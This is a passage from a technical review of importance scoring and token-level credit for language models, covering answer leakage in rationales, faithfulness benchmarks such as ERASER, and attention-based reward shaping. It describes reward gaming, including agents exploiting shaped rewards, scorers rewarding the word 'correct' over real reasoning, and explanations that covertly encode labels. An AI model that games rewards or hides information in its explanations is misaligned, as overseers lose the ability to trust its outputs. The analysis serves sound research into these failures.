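The loss at 1.5B is large and appeared in every repetition. At 7B, the results are too noisy to tell whether there is one. In the larger distilled model, the three repetitions gave −7.2, +22.8 and −18.8 points, and Mishra rightly calls this unresolved rather than evidence of no effect.

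Mishra attributes the damage to answer-based scores protecting one head and ranking the others more or less arbitrarily. The study's own control suggests that this explanation is incomplete. Scoring the answer without the reasoning avoids saturation, since the loss is then well above 1, but pruning by those scores was just as harmful, with drops of 27.6 points in the distilled 1.5B model and 35.9 in the ordinary one. The damage therefore doesn't require saturation. A simpler explanation is that the pruned model has to write its own reasoning to solve a problem, and answer-only scores give little protection to the heads it needs for that.

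Mishra preregistered the prediction that models with more concentrated importance would lose more accuracy. If anything, the results went the other way, with a rank correlation of −0.80. The most concentrated model showed no detectable loss, and the least concentrated one lost the most. With only four models, two of them very noisy, this can't establish the opposite relationship either. Mishra adds that concentration is confounded with size because both highly concentrated models are the 7B ones, but the reported figures show one at each size, and both are distilled.

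Perplexity would not have reliably revealed the problem, because in the ordinary 7B model, answer-based pruning gave lower average accuracy but slightly better predictions of the reasoning tokens.

Mishra describes scoring the answer as a naive but plausible choice, and does not claim that existing pruning methods make this mistake. The two closest methods use other targets.

### From heads to words

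The pruning results don't directly measure token credit, since no word received a score and no model was trained on a reward. But the same concern about $F$, the output that an importance score explains, applies to token credit. If $F$ is the probability of an answer that the text has already stated, the scores reflect how the model repeats the answer and reveal little about how it found it. This applies to any method that traces the final answer back through finished reasoning. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026), for example, uses integrated gradients towards the final answer to choose which parts of the reasoning to train on, so a segment that merely restates the answer could score highly.

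The lesson applies less directly to a judge that outputs "True" or "False", because it has no such word to copy from the jacket response. It can treat "so this is correct" as a verdict to repeat, or disagree with it.

The closest test on text is *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* by Singh and Hakkani-Tür (2026). They shortened solutions to GSM8K problems one token at a time, always deleting the token whose removal least reduced a target probability. The target was either the probability of the answer alone or the joint probability of the answer and the remaining reasoning. They then trained a weaker model, Llama 2 7B, on the shortened solutions.

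With the joint target, numbers and equations were kept far more often than other words. With the answer alone as the target, this preference was weaker, deletion was closer to random across most types of word, and the weaker model learned less from the result. One would expect this if stating the answer makes much of the working unnecessary. But Singh and Hakkani-Tür put the final result and the intermediate calculations in the same category, so their analysis can't show whether the answer was kept while the working was deleted. Using a weaker model to choose the deletions also did more damage than changing the target.

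One way to avoid the problem is to explain each reasoning step instead of only the last one. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) remove each part of the question and each reasoning step in turn, and measure how the probability of every later step changes. They point out that attribution to the final answer alone misses the effects on intermediate steps. In the jacket example, the target would include the first "100", which the model can't copy from anywhere, so the decision to divide by 0.8 could get credit for it. Most of the credit for the last "100" would still go to the first. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, also follows evidence both through the reasoning and directly to the answer.

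### Explanations that give away the label

Researchers knew about leakage before reasoning models, from work on rationales, which are short written explanations of why a label is right. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) trained a model to predict labels from human-written rationales alone. On E-SNLI, which adds rationales to the sentence pairs in SNLI, the model was right 97.67% of the time. Adding the sentence pairs raised this only to 98.72%.

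In one example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, the label is "neutral" and the rationale is "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother". The phrase "does not imply" more or less states the label. They note that the instructions asked people to write self-contained rationales, which probably explains some of the high accuracy. On the first version of CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions with rationales, the rationales and answer choices alone gave 84.84% accuracy, and adding the question raised this to 90.42%.

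They mainly asked whether a model that writes both a label and a rationale produces them by related means, and they tested this in two ways on Google's language model T5. When they added noise to the input, the labels and rationales broke down at similar noise levels. They also used gradients to find the input words that mattered most for the label, masked those words and retrained the model. This harmed the rationales more than masking random words did, and masking the words that mattered for the rationale harmed the labels.

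Wiegreffe and colleagues treat this association as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful rationale. Leakage is another reason for caution. Their example outputs put the label before the rationale, so the model could build its rationale around a label it had already written. A wrong label would then tend to produce a bad rationale even if the two had little else in common.

### Using saliency to find the leak

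A method that favours verdict words is useful for finding them. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to grade rationales. Its score is meant to measure how much a rationale helps to predict the right label, excluding any help that comes from restating that label.

RORA first trains a small, simple model to predict the label from the rationale alone and uses integrated gradients to score each word. It then averages each word's scores over the dataset and marks the words whose average is above a threshold. Jiang and colleagues choose a weak model because it can't learn to reason and has to rely on shortcuts. Averaging also favours verdict words, which tend to point to the same label in every rationale.

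A second model then rewrites the marked passages to suit each possible label, while the correct label stays the same. Finally, RORA trains an evaluation model on all the versions, with a penalty that discourages it from using anything that predicts the label in only some of them. The score is the average gain in log-probability for the right label $y$ when the evaluation model has the rationale $r$ as well as the question $x$, compared with a model that has only the question:

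$$\hat S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(y\mid x,r)-\log p_0(y\mid x)\right]$$

For a yes/no question on which the baseline model is at 50%, the highest possible score is $\log 2$, or about 0.693.

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions. One asks whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, and the facts in its human-written rationale include that people can ride horses. They compared such rationales with versions that leak the label:

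| Rationale | RORA | Same score without the leakage correction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | 0.121 |
| Relevant facts plus "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.673 |
| Question and answer combined into a statement | 0.043 | 0.505 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.038 | 0.673 |

Without the correction, the bare answer scores more than five times as high as the facts and is close to the maximum. With the correction, adding the answer to the facts barely changes the score. RORA gave similar results on a set of multiple-choice questions, where the facts scored 1.30 and the bare answer 0.025.

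RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters, but so did the uncorrected score. For individual rationales, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, which is modest but clearly better than the 0.05 for an earlier method called REV. RORA doesn't measure whether a rationale is true.

These results support the whole procedure more than the saliency step. The uncorrected version leaves out the detection, the rewriting and the penalty, so the comparison can't show how well integrated gradients found the leaks. The detector would also mark words that predict a label across a dataset without stating it. Jiang and colleagues argue that the rewriting limits this harm, because it tends to restore words that have little connection with the label.

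The detector also depends on the label having the same wording throughout. Averaging over a dataset would pick out "correct", but not the "100" in the jacket response, because 100 is the answer to very few other questions. For their multiple-choice data, Jiang and colleagues had to use a different small model that compares the rationale with each answer choice. (The section "What happened when models were trained on gradient-based token credit" covers corrections that people have made by hand for answer markers.)

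### Why an important word may explain nothing

If someone changes every "100" in the jacket reasoning to "96", the official answer will probably change to 96. The stated number determines the reply, so a high importance score for it is faithful. But the number isn't evidence that the jacket cost 100 euros, because a wrong number would have had the same influence. The evidence is in the division, which may get a low score because the model can write the reply without it once the number has been stated.

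Lee and colleagues show that giving a model the answer in advance can make its solutions worse training data. They had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to the same 935 maths problems. For the first set, the prompt contained only the problem. For the second, it also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrived at it. They kept only solutions with the right answer and trained a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set. The first copy scored 95.1% on MATH-500 and the second 78.9%. Shortening the first set to match the second made no real difference, so length was not the cause.

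The harm came mainly from asking the model to argue towards a known answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive it first, a copy trained on the resulting solutions scored 90.7%. A copy trained only on solutions that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning scored 64.2%, compared with 86.2% for a copy trained on solutions that stated it later.

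## Why faithfulness benchmarks can reward highlighting the verdict

RORA gives a low score to a rationale that only restates the answer, but the usual tests of importance scores don't correct for this. They check whether the scorer's output depends on the highlighted words, so a method can do well by highlighting "correct".

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed the two most common measures as part of a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $p(x)$ be the probability the scorer gives to its own prediction for a text $x$, and let $R$ be the highlighted words:

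$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus R),\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(R)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when one removes the highlighted words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when one keeps only those words, and lower is better, despite the name. DeYoung and colleagues turn importance scores into highlights by taking the highest-scoring tokens, for example the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results.

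The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) calls the two measures widely adopted. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses them to judge explanations of pruned language models.

### Both measures on the toy scorer

The toy scorer and the fact-based scorer from "Why the mathematics favours verdict words and negations" both give the full response a probability of 0.924. The toy scorer relies mainly on "correct", which the fact-based scorer ignores.

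| Highlighted | Toy scorer: comprehensiveness | Toy scorer: sufficiency | Fact-based scorer: comprehensiveness | Fact-based scorer: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 0.742 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.877 |
| All three facts | 0.193 | 0.742 | 0.877 | 0 |

With the toy scorer, "correct" scores better than the facts on both measures. Here, the highlight that scores better on one measure must also score better on the other, because each highlight consists of exactly what the other leaves out, so the comprehensiveness of one is the sufficiency of the other. The comparison also gives the facts an advantage, because it highlights three of them and only one verdict word. A single fact gets 0.043 for comprehensiveness and 0.848 for sufficiency.

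*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a stricter version that counts only whether the prediction changes. If the toy scorer labels a response good above a probability of 0.5, highlighting "correct" passes both tests and highlighting the three facts fails both.

Rewarding highlights on the verdict is reasonable if the aim is to explain the scorer. DeYoung and colleagues call highlights faithful when they mark the inputs the model relied on most, and the toy scorer relies most on "correct". The measures also correctly give the opposite ranking for the fact-based scorer, so they can distinguish two scorers that agree on every response an honest writer would produce.

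The faithfulness measures do not test whether the jacket really cost 100 euros. If someone uses the benchmark to choose a token-credit method for the toy scorer, they will pick one that gives most of the reward to the word "correct".

### Agreement with human highlights

ERASER also measures how well a method agrees with highlights made by people, who presumably mark the evidence. This measure can favour a different method from the faithfulness measures. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human highlights, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417. LIME got 0.280, barely above the 0.259 for random scores. Yet LIME did better than attention on both faithfulness measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 and a marginally better sufficiency.

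Human highlights can also reveal the label. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence for entailment and at least one in each sentence for contradiction. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. A highlight in the first sentence therefore rules out "neutral", whatever the word is.

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) trained BERT on both full texts and texts reduced to the human highlights. The model then classified e-SNLI almost perfectly from the highlights alone, which they attribute to this kind of leakage.

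On MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset, human highlights worked more as intended. A BERT model trained only on full texts got 68% right when given the full text and 74% when given only the highlighted sentences. In about 7% of cases, though, the model was right with the full text and wrong with the highlights alone. Agreement with human highlights is thus a rough guide to the evidence, and scoring methods by it may reward them for copying the annotation rules.

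### Higher scores for the same highlights

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) that one can greatly raise ERASER scores without changing the highlights. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it.

They put a BERT classifier inside a wrapper that uses a second BERT model to detect whether an input is a complete text, only the highlighted words, or the text without those words. The wrapper passes complete texts to the original classifier, so the predictions and highlights stay the same. When it detects highlighted words alone, it outputs 100% confidence in the original label, and when it detects the remaining text, 0%.

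The table shows the results for film reviews when each method highlights 10% of the words. Sufficiency scores follow the ERASER definition, where lower is better, because Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign.

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
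| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

Random highlights on the wrapped classifier scored better than every method's highlights on the original classifier, in both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The classifier's F1 score was 92.4 with and without the wrapper. Comprehensiveness had more room to improve because the original classifier was still 77.7% confident on average without the highlighted words. Sufficiency was already close to its best possible value.

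One can defend the measures by pointing out that the wrapped classifier is a different model, which does react to missing words, and that the measures capture this accurately. Nobody has suggested that ordinary classifiers contain a detector for missing words. The experiment shows only that a classifier's behaviour on texts with words removed need not reveal anything about its behaviour on complete texts.

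Hsia and colleagues argue that efforts to raise a benchmark score should lead to real progress, as they did in image recognition, and that these faithfulness measures don't meet that standard. DeYoung and colleagues had been fairly cautious, calling the measurement of faithfulness an open question and preferring "results board" to "leaderboard".

### Deleted text is unlike training text

The wrapper works because incomplete texts are easy to recognise. Deleting "correct" from the jacket response leaves a final clause reading "so this is", and keeping only the highlighted words leaves a fragment. Neither resembles the complete responses a scorer is trained on, so the scorer's output may fall because evidence is missing or because the text is unfamiliar.

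Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, consider this standard objection too weak. They argue that, for one trained model, removing the words is unambiguously what made the output fall, and that asking what the model would have done if it had been familiar with texts with missing words is asking about a different model.

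They prefer an objection based on what people expect from an explanation. Most people take an importance score to reflect what a model learned from its data. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words by sentiment, then explain its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token. Every score depends on the model's output for the mask token, which never occurred in training. That output, and therefore the score, comes largely from the model's design and random starting weights.

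Their remedy is to add a shortened copy of each training text, keeping 5% to 50% of the tokens and the original label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words removed. It also changed the faithfulness scores a lot. In one test, a random search tried many highlights and kept the best. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the comprehensiveness of its highlights fell from 55.8 points with ordinary classifiers to 31.6 with the retrained ones.

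Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs made the measures easier to optimise. That seems likely, although the retrained classifiers may also use different words, which would change the scores even if the measures had worked before.

The random search got better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons, and on SNLI the few words it kept made ordinary classifiers slightly more confident than the full text did. A method can therefore do well by searching for the words that most affect the scorer's output. Hase and colleagues recommend a more efficient search for the same purpose, once the classifier has been trained on shortened texts. If such a search could keep only one word, it would always return "correct" for the toy scorer.

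Their retraining could even increase the reliance on verdict words. If the shortened copy of a good response keeps "correct" and loses the facts, the scorer learns to predict "good" from that word alone. Carton and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for human highlights. A model trained only on complete texts probably makes the highlights look less informative than they are, because it handles shortened text poorly. A model also trained on highlighted texts may make them look too informative, because it can learn to infer the label from the highlighting itself.

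### Highlights that work as a code

A model can learn such a code even when people don't choose the highlights. Hsia and colleagues give the example of a system that highlights a full stop when it predicts "positive" and a comma when it predicts "negative". A second model that receives only the punctuation mark can recover the prediction perfectly, so the highlight looks sufficient even though the punctuation contains no evidence.

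In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found this behaviour in methods that train one model to select features and another to predict the label from the selection. One such method, L2X, classified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single selected pixel. One pixel isn't enough to distinguish a 3 from an 8. The selecting model had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the label in the location of the pixel it passed to the other model.

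If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and each extra selected feature carries a penalty, then the best solution to the training objective provably selects at most one feature. To convey the label, the selecting model only needs to assign a different feature to each one.

The same objective leaves out words that determine which other words matter. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives an example with three random bits, $a$, $b$ and $c$. The label equals $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c=1$, and $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c=0$. An explanation that highlights $a$ when $c=1$ and $b$ when $c=0$ never shows $c$.

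Suppose it highlights $a$, and $a=1$. Someone who knows only that $a=1$ should put the probability of label 1 at 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. Someone who knows the highlighting rule can also infer that $c=1$ and put it at 0.9. Puli and colleagues call an explanation encoding if the choice of words adds information about the label $y$ in this way. In symbols, with $E_v$ recording whether the explanation selected the set of inputs $v$, and $x_v$ for the values of those inputs, this means

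$$q(y\mid x_v=a,\;E_v=1)\neq q(y\mid x_v=a)$$

for some selections that actually occur. (Here $a$ stands for any values the selected inputs may take.)

Some proposed repairs fail to detect this. ROAR removes the highlighted features from the data, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. In the three-bit example, the remaining features predict nothing, so ROAR gives the encoding explanation a perfect score. Jethani and colleagues had proposed an alternative, EVAL-X, which trains a separate evaluator on texts with words masked at random. The evaluator never learns the selecting model's code, so it should predict poorly if the highlighted words mean little by themselves.

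Hsia and colleagues also found a way around EVAL-X. They took a classifier's prediction for a film review and highlighted the words in it that were most typical of that label in the training data. This method uses nothing from the classifier except its prediction. EVAL-X's accuracy was 83.7% with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, compared with 92.5% for the classifier itself. They counted a fall of more than 10% as detection, so EVAL-X detected the method with one or five words but not with ten or more.

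Puli and colleagues partly defend EVAL-X by proving that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score can't be encoding. But this guarantee applies only to the best possible score, which may be unattainable when the number of highlighted words is limited. In the three-bit example, showing both $c$ and the relevant bit gives an EVAL-X score (an average log-probability) of −0.33. If only one bit may be shown, the encoding explanation scores −0.44, which is better than the −0.61 for the non-encoding explanation that always shows $a$.

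The measure STRIPE-X subtracts a penalty from an explanation's score for any information about the label in its choice of which words to highlight. If the penalty is large enough and the models used to estimate the score are accurate, every encoding explanation ranks below every non-encoding one.

One test of Llama 3's explanations used reviews of the form "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed by either "That is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama 3 had to predict the sentiment about the film and select every word its choice was based on. In more than 70% of cases, it selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Leaving out that sentence is an error because "hollow" alone doesn't show whether it describes the day or the film. Scoring words by deletion would probably have given "reverse" a high score, much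 as it does "not".

### Verdict words pass the test for encoding

None of these repairs would stop a benchmark from rewarding verdict words, because a verdict word states the answer itself, so the method doesn't have to encode the answer in its choice of which words to highlight. Suppose a method always highlights the last line of a response. That choice never varies, so it can't carry information, and the explanation isn't encoding under Puli and colleagues' definition. If the writer ends with "correct" exactly when all the facts hold, the last line perfectly predicts whether the response is right. EVAL-X would then give the method the best possible score, and STRIPE-X would subtract nothing from it.

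Puli and colleagues distinguish explanations of the data, whose highlighted words should predict the true label, from explanations of a model, whose highlighted words should predict the model's output. Highlighting "correct" does well on the first test when the writer is honest, even if the scorer ignores the word. It does well on the second with the toy scorer, even if the writer uses the word dishonestly. Neither result shows that the word makes a response good.

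### Tests on large language models

Much recent work adapts the same measures to models that generate text. To avoid all-or-nothing deletion, one adaptation masks words at random and measures how much the model's next-word prediction changes. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with probability equal to its importance score, and soft comprehensiveness removes it with that probability. A higher value is better on both measures.

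Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method's average score then affects the result. In a 50-word text, a method with an average score of 0.8 keeps about 40 words in the sufficiency test, while a method with an average of 0.2 keeps about ten. The first method will usually look better even if both rank the words identically. It also removes more words in the comprehensiveness test, so it tends to score better on that test too.

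They correct this by raising every score to a power, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, their own method did well on the corrected comprehensiveness measure, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the measure still favours verdict words as much as before, since they are a good choice when a method may keep only a few words.

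Deletion is also harder to interpret when a model can answer without the deleted text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes source sentences and checks whether the model still produces the same statement. Removal has a limited effect for every method tested, because models can write plausible text from memory. Similarly, a judge could work out the price of the jacket from the question, so its output could barely change when steps are deleted from the response. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that unnatural input can make a model refuse to answer, and that synthetic replacements may contain patterns the model can exploit.

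Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also miss biases in the importance methods. When Kamp and colleagues applied both measures to their classifiers trained on meaningless punctuation, every method scored 0.00 or 0.01 on comprehensiveness and between −0.07 and 0.00 on sufficiency. Kamp and colleagues consider this useful because scores near zero correctly indicate that the classifier has learned nothing. But the scores did not reveal the bias of the plain gradient method, which was the largest of any method.

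A benchmark can instead test whether an explanation helps predict what the model will do on a changed input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) does this for explanations that language models write about their own answers. The explanations help overall, but in about 7% of cases for the strongest models and 15% for two small ones, every predictor that used the explanation was wrong.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would let four men die, and swerving, which would kill four women. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. This kind of test is promising for verdict words because it changes the text but keeps it complete. The result still depends on which changes the test includes. If the wording and the facts always change together, an explanation that cites only "correct" may predict the model's behaviour very well.

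### Measures that disagree

A benchmark's ranking also depends on which measure it uses. If the jacket response says "correct" twice and either copy is enough for the toy scorer, comprehensiveness ranks a single fact above one copy of the verdict, because deleting one copy leaves the other in place. Sufficiency reverses the order, since keeping only one copy lowers the score by 0.193 and keeping only one fact lowers it by 0.848.

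Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three common measures. The third is infidelity, which uses the importance scores to predict how the output will change and penalises the squared error. In their view, the measures can disagree without any of them being broken, because "accurately reflects the model" leaves several choices open, including which altered texts to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results.

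They argue that these choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit, which has to state the principal reasons. The notice's form and purpose settle some of the choices but not others.

This is a reasonable reply to people who want to give up on measuring faithfulness, but it also means that a good score in one setting doesn't carry over to another. Sarpong and Commey mention the extreme case of evaluations that check whether the attribution scores add up to the change in output. Any method that guarantees this by construction, such as integrated gradients, passes automatically.

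### Checks for a benchmark of token credit

Assigning credit to tokens requires comparisons that separate what the scorer relies on from what makes the response good. A simple one is to mask the verdict words, then compare how importance methods rank the remaining words. In the jacket response, one could replace "so this is correct" with a neutral closing line to avoid leaving a broken sentence. "Correct" is easy to find, but it is harder to decide whether to mask the final "100", which both states the answer and is part of the content.

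The benchmark should also change the content while keeping the wording as similar as possible. The edited response could multiply 80 by 1.2, get 96, and keep the heading, the bullets, "rather than" and "so this is correct". People write wrong solutions like this, so a change in the score is less likely to be merely the result of strange-looking text.

The two kinds of edit give quite different results for the two scorers, counting a response as good only if all three facts hold:

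| Edit | Fall in the toy scorer's output | Fall in the fact-based scorer's output | Is the response still good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove "correct" | 0.742 | 0 | Yes |
| Make one fact wrong and keep "correct" | 0.043 | 0.805 | No |

A benchmark should report reliance (the middle columns) separately from quality (the last column). For reliance, it would test whether a method's importance scores predict changes in the scorer's output. For quality, it would test whether the same scores identify the words whose meaning determines whether the response is good. An answer checker can settle that for the jacket problem, but open-ended writing would need human judgements of each edit, preferably from people who don't know the scorer's output.

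Hase and colleagues similarly warn that importance scores in general don't justify a decision as the right one. With the toy scorer, deletion would do very well on reliance while giving most of its weight to a word that doesn't affect quality.

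## How weighting tokens changes what training optimises

When importance scores determine how much credit each token gets, a word that affects the score but not the quality of the response can change how a model writes. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, Attention Based Credit, which uses a reward model's attention weights to spread its score over the tokens of a response. The reward model already computes these weights, so the token rewards require almost no extra computation.

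Suppose the reward model gives a finished response of $T$ tokens the score $r$. Let $\alpha_t$ be the attention from the last position to token $t$ in the last layer, averaged over heads and rescaled to sum to one over the response. Token $t$ then receives

$$\hat r_t=\beta\,\alpha_t\,r+(1-\beta)\,r\,\mathbf{1}[t=T]$$

The second term adds reward only at the last token. With $\beta=0$, the whole reward arrives at the end, as in standard training. With $\beta=1$, attention distributes all of it across the tokens.

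Chan and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. GPT-2 wrote film reviews and earned reward for positive sentiment, a 6-billion-parameter model summarised Reddit posts, and a 7-billion-parameter model answered users' requests. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Attention Based Credit | Whole reward at the end | Equal share for every token |
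|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 |
| Dialogue | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 |

The clearest gain is on film reviews, where the method matched the best reward of standard training in fewer than half as many steps. But this task can't show whether attention gives too much credit to verdict words, because the aim is to sound positive, which makes "wonderful" both a verdict word and the content.

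On summaries, the intervals overlap. On dialogue, equal shares recover 0.66 of the 0.77 points gained, or about 86%, using no information about which tokens matter. In 69% of dialogue comparisons, an automatic judge preferred the model trained with attention to the one trained with the reward at the end. Chan and colleagues don't report this comparison for equal shares, so it is unclear how much of the preference is due to attention.

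Much of the benefit seems to come from spreading the reward by any method. When Chan and colleagues forced the reviews to be longer, up to 140–160 tokens, standard training became unstable and some runs failed, while every method that spread the reward stayed stable.

### The proof that the best policy stays the same

Chan and colleagues also offer a proof that their method is safe: a model that is optimal for the new reward is optimal for the original one. They conclude that it has no downside for finding a policy that maximises reward. (A policy is the model's rule for choosing the next token.)

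Such a guarantee would be valuable, because extra rewards often backfire. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles instead.

The proof relies on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell about potential-based shaping. Let $s$ be the text so far and $s'$ the text after one more token. A potential $\Phi$ assigns a number to every unfinished text, and the extra reward for the new token is

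$$F=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

The discount $\gamma$ is 1 here. When we add up these extra rewards, every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so cancels. If the last potential is zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s)$. This is the same whichever token comes next, so it cannot change which token is best. The model cannot control the sum, but single steps may still earn a positive extra reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

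Chan and colleagues define their potential as $r$ times the total attention on the tokens written so far, so each new token adds $\alpha_t r$, as required. But $r$ and the attention weights both come from the finished response, so the potential depends on more than the text so far.

Suppose a model has written everything but the last token. Ending A would give a total reward of 1.0 and receive 20% of the attention. Ending B, a verdict word, would give a total reward of 0.9 and receive 90% of the attention.

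| | Ending A | Ending B |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Share of attention on the last token | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Reward that goes to earlier tokens | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Reward that goes to the last token | 0.20 | 0.81 |

The same unfinished text has a potential of 0.80 if it ends in A and 0.09 if it ends in B, which the theorem doesn't allow.

Forbes and colleagues give a more general condition for potentials that depend on any variables. With $\gamma=1$, the expected difference between the final potential and the current one must not depend on the next token. Here that difference is 0.20 for A and 0.81 for B. They also describe an earlier method for turning rewards into potentials that was thought to preserve the best policy until another group proved that it could change every choice after the first.

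Even a valid guarantee that a method preserves the best policy would not rule out downsides. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, used the video game Montezuma's Revenge to test three methods with this guarantee, and none beat a plain exploration bonus that lacked it.

### Why training can still prefer the worse ending

The proposition is true in the sense that any policy that maximises the expected total under one reward also maximises it under the other. This is because the attention weights sum to one, so the token rewards add up to $\beta r+(1-\beta)r=r$.

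But PPO, the algorithm in these experiments, doesn't train each token on the total. It uses the reward from that token onward and compares it with a learned estimate of what to expect. For token $t$, that reward is

$$G_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\hat r_k=r-\beta\,r\,P_t,\qquad P_t=\sum_{k<t}\alpha_k$$

$P_t$ is the share of attention on the tokens before $t$. Leaving out earlier rewards is normally harmless, because a choice can't affect rewards already received. In Attention Based Credit, a choice can change the rewards of earlier tokens, because the reward model computes the attention only after the response is complete. Choosing B takes 0.71 of reward away from the earlier tokens, but the rewards counted for that choice don't include this reduction.

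With $\beta=1$, training compares 0.20 for A with 0.81 for B and favours B. The learned estimate doesn't help, since it depends only on the text so far and lowers both numbers equally. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove that subtracting a quantity from a token's reward introduces no bias if the quantity depends only on what came before the token. The missing amount $\beta r P_t$ depends on the token itself, so the proof doesn't cover it.

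Chan and colleagues caution that their proposition wouldn't hold at $\beta=1$, but the problem appears at much smaller values of $\beta$. The last token receives $1-0.8\beta$ if it is A and $0.9-0.09\beta$ if it is B, so training favours B whenever $\beta$ is above about 0.14. In their sweep over $\beta$ on film reviews, average reward rose steadily as $\beta$ increased. This doesn't contradict the example, because the words that attract attention in that task may well be the ones that raise the reward.

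The bias also varies with a token's position. For the first token, $P_t$ is zero and $G_t$ is the full reward. For the last token, $G_t$ includes only that token's own share and the part of the reward that arrives at the end anyway. The bias is largest near the end, where verdict words tend to appear.

Equal shares cause a milder version of the problem. Among responses of the same length, they shrink $G_t$ by the same factor whichever token the model chooses, so training still favours the better token. But suppose a model can stop at token 50 or continue to token 100, and the total reward is 1 either way. With $\beta=1$, token 50 is credited with 0.02 if the model stops and 0.51 if it continues, so training favours the longer response.

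Adding the missing reward back would remove the bias. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes this correction for potentials that depend on the chosen action. For Attention Based Credit, it means adding $\beta rP_t$ to $G_t$. The sum is $r$ for every token, so it no longer depends on the attention weights.

### Weighting a shared advantage

Most newer methods multiply GRPO's shared advantage by a token weight. They therefore subtract the baseline, the group's mean reward, before weighting, which makes them safer than Attention Based Credit in some cases.

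Let $R(v)$ be the expected reward if the model writes token $v$ next, $w(v)$ the token's weight and $b$ the baseline. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average update after a text $h$ is

$$\sum_v \pi(v\mid h)\;w(v)\,\bigl(R(v)-b\bigr)\,\nabla\log\pi(v\mid h)$$

$\pi(v\mid h)$ is the probability of writing $v$ given $h$. If all the weights are equal, $b$ has no effect on average, because probabilities sum to one, so they can't all rise and the terms with $b$ cancel. If the weights differ between tokens, these terms don't cancel, and the model trains as if the reward for $v$ were $w(v)(R(v)-b)$.

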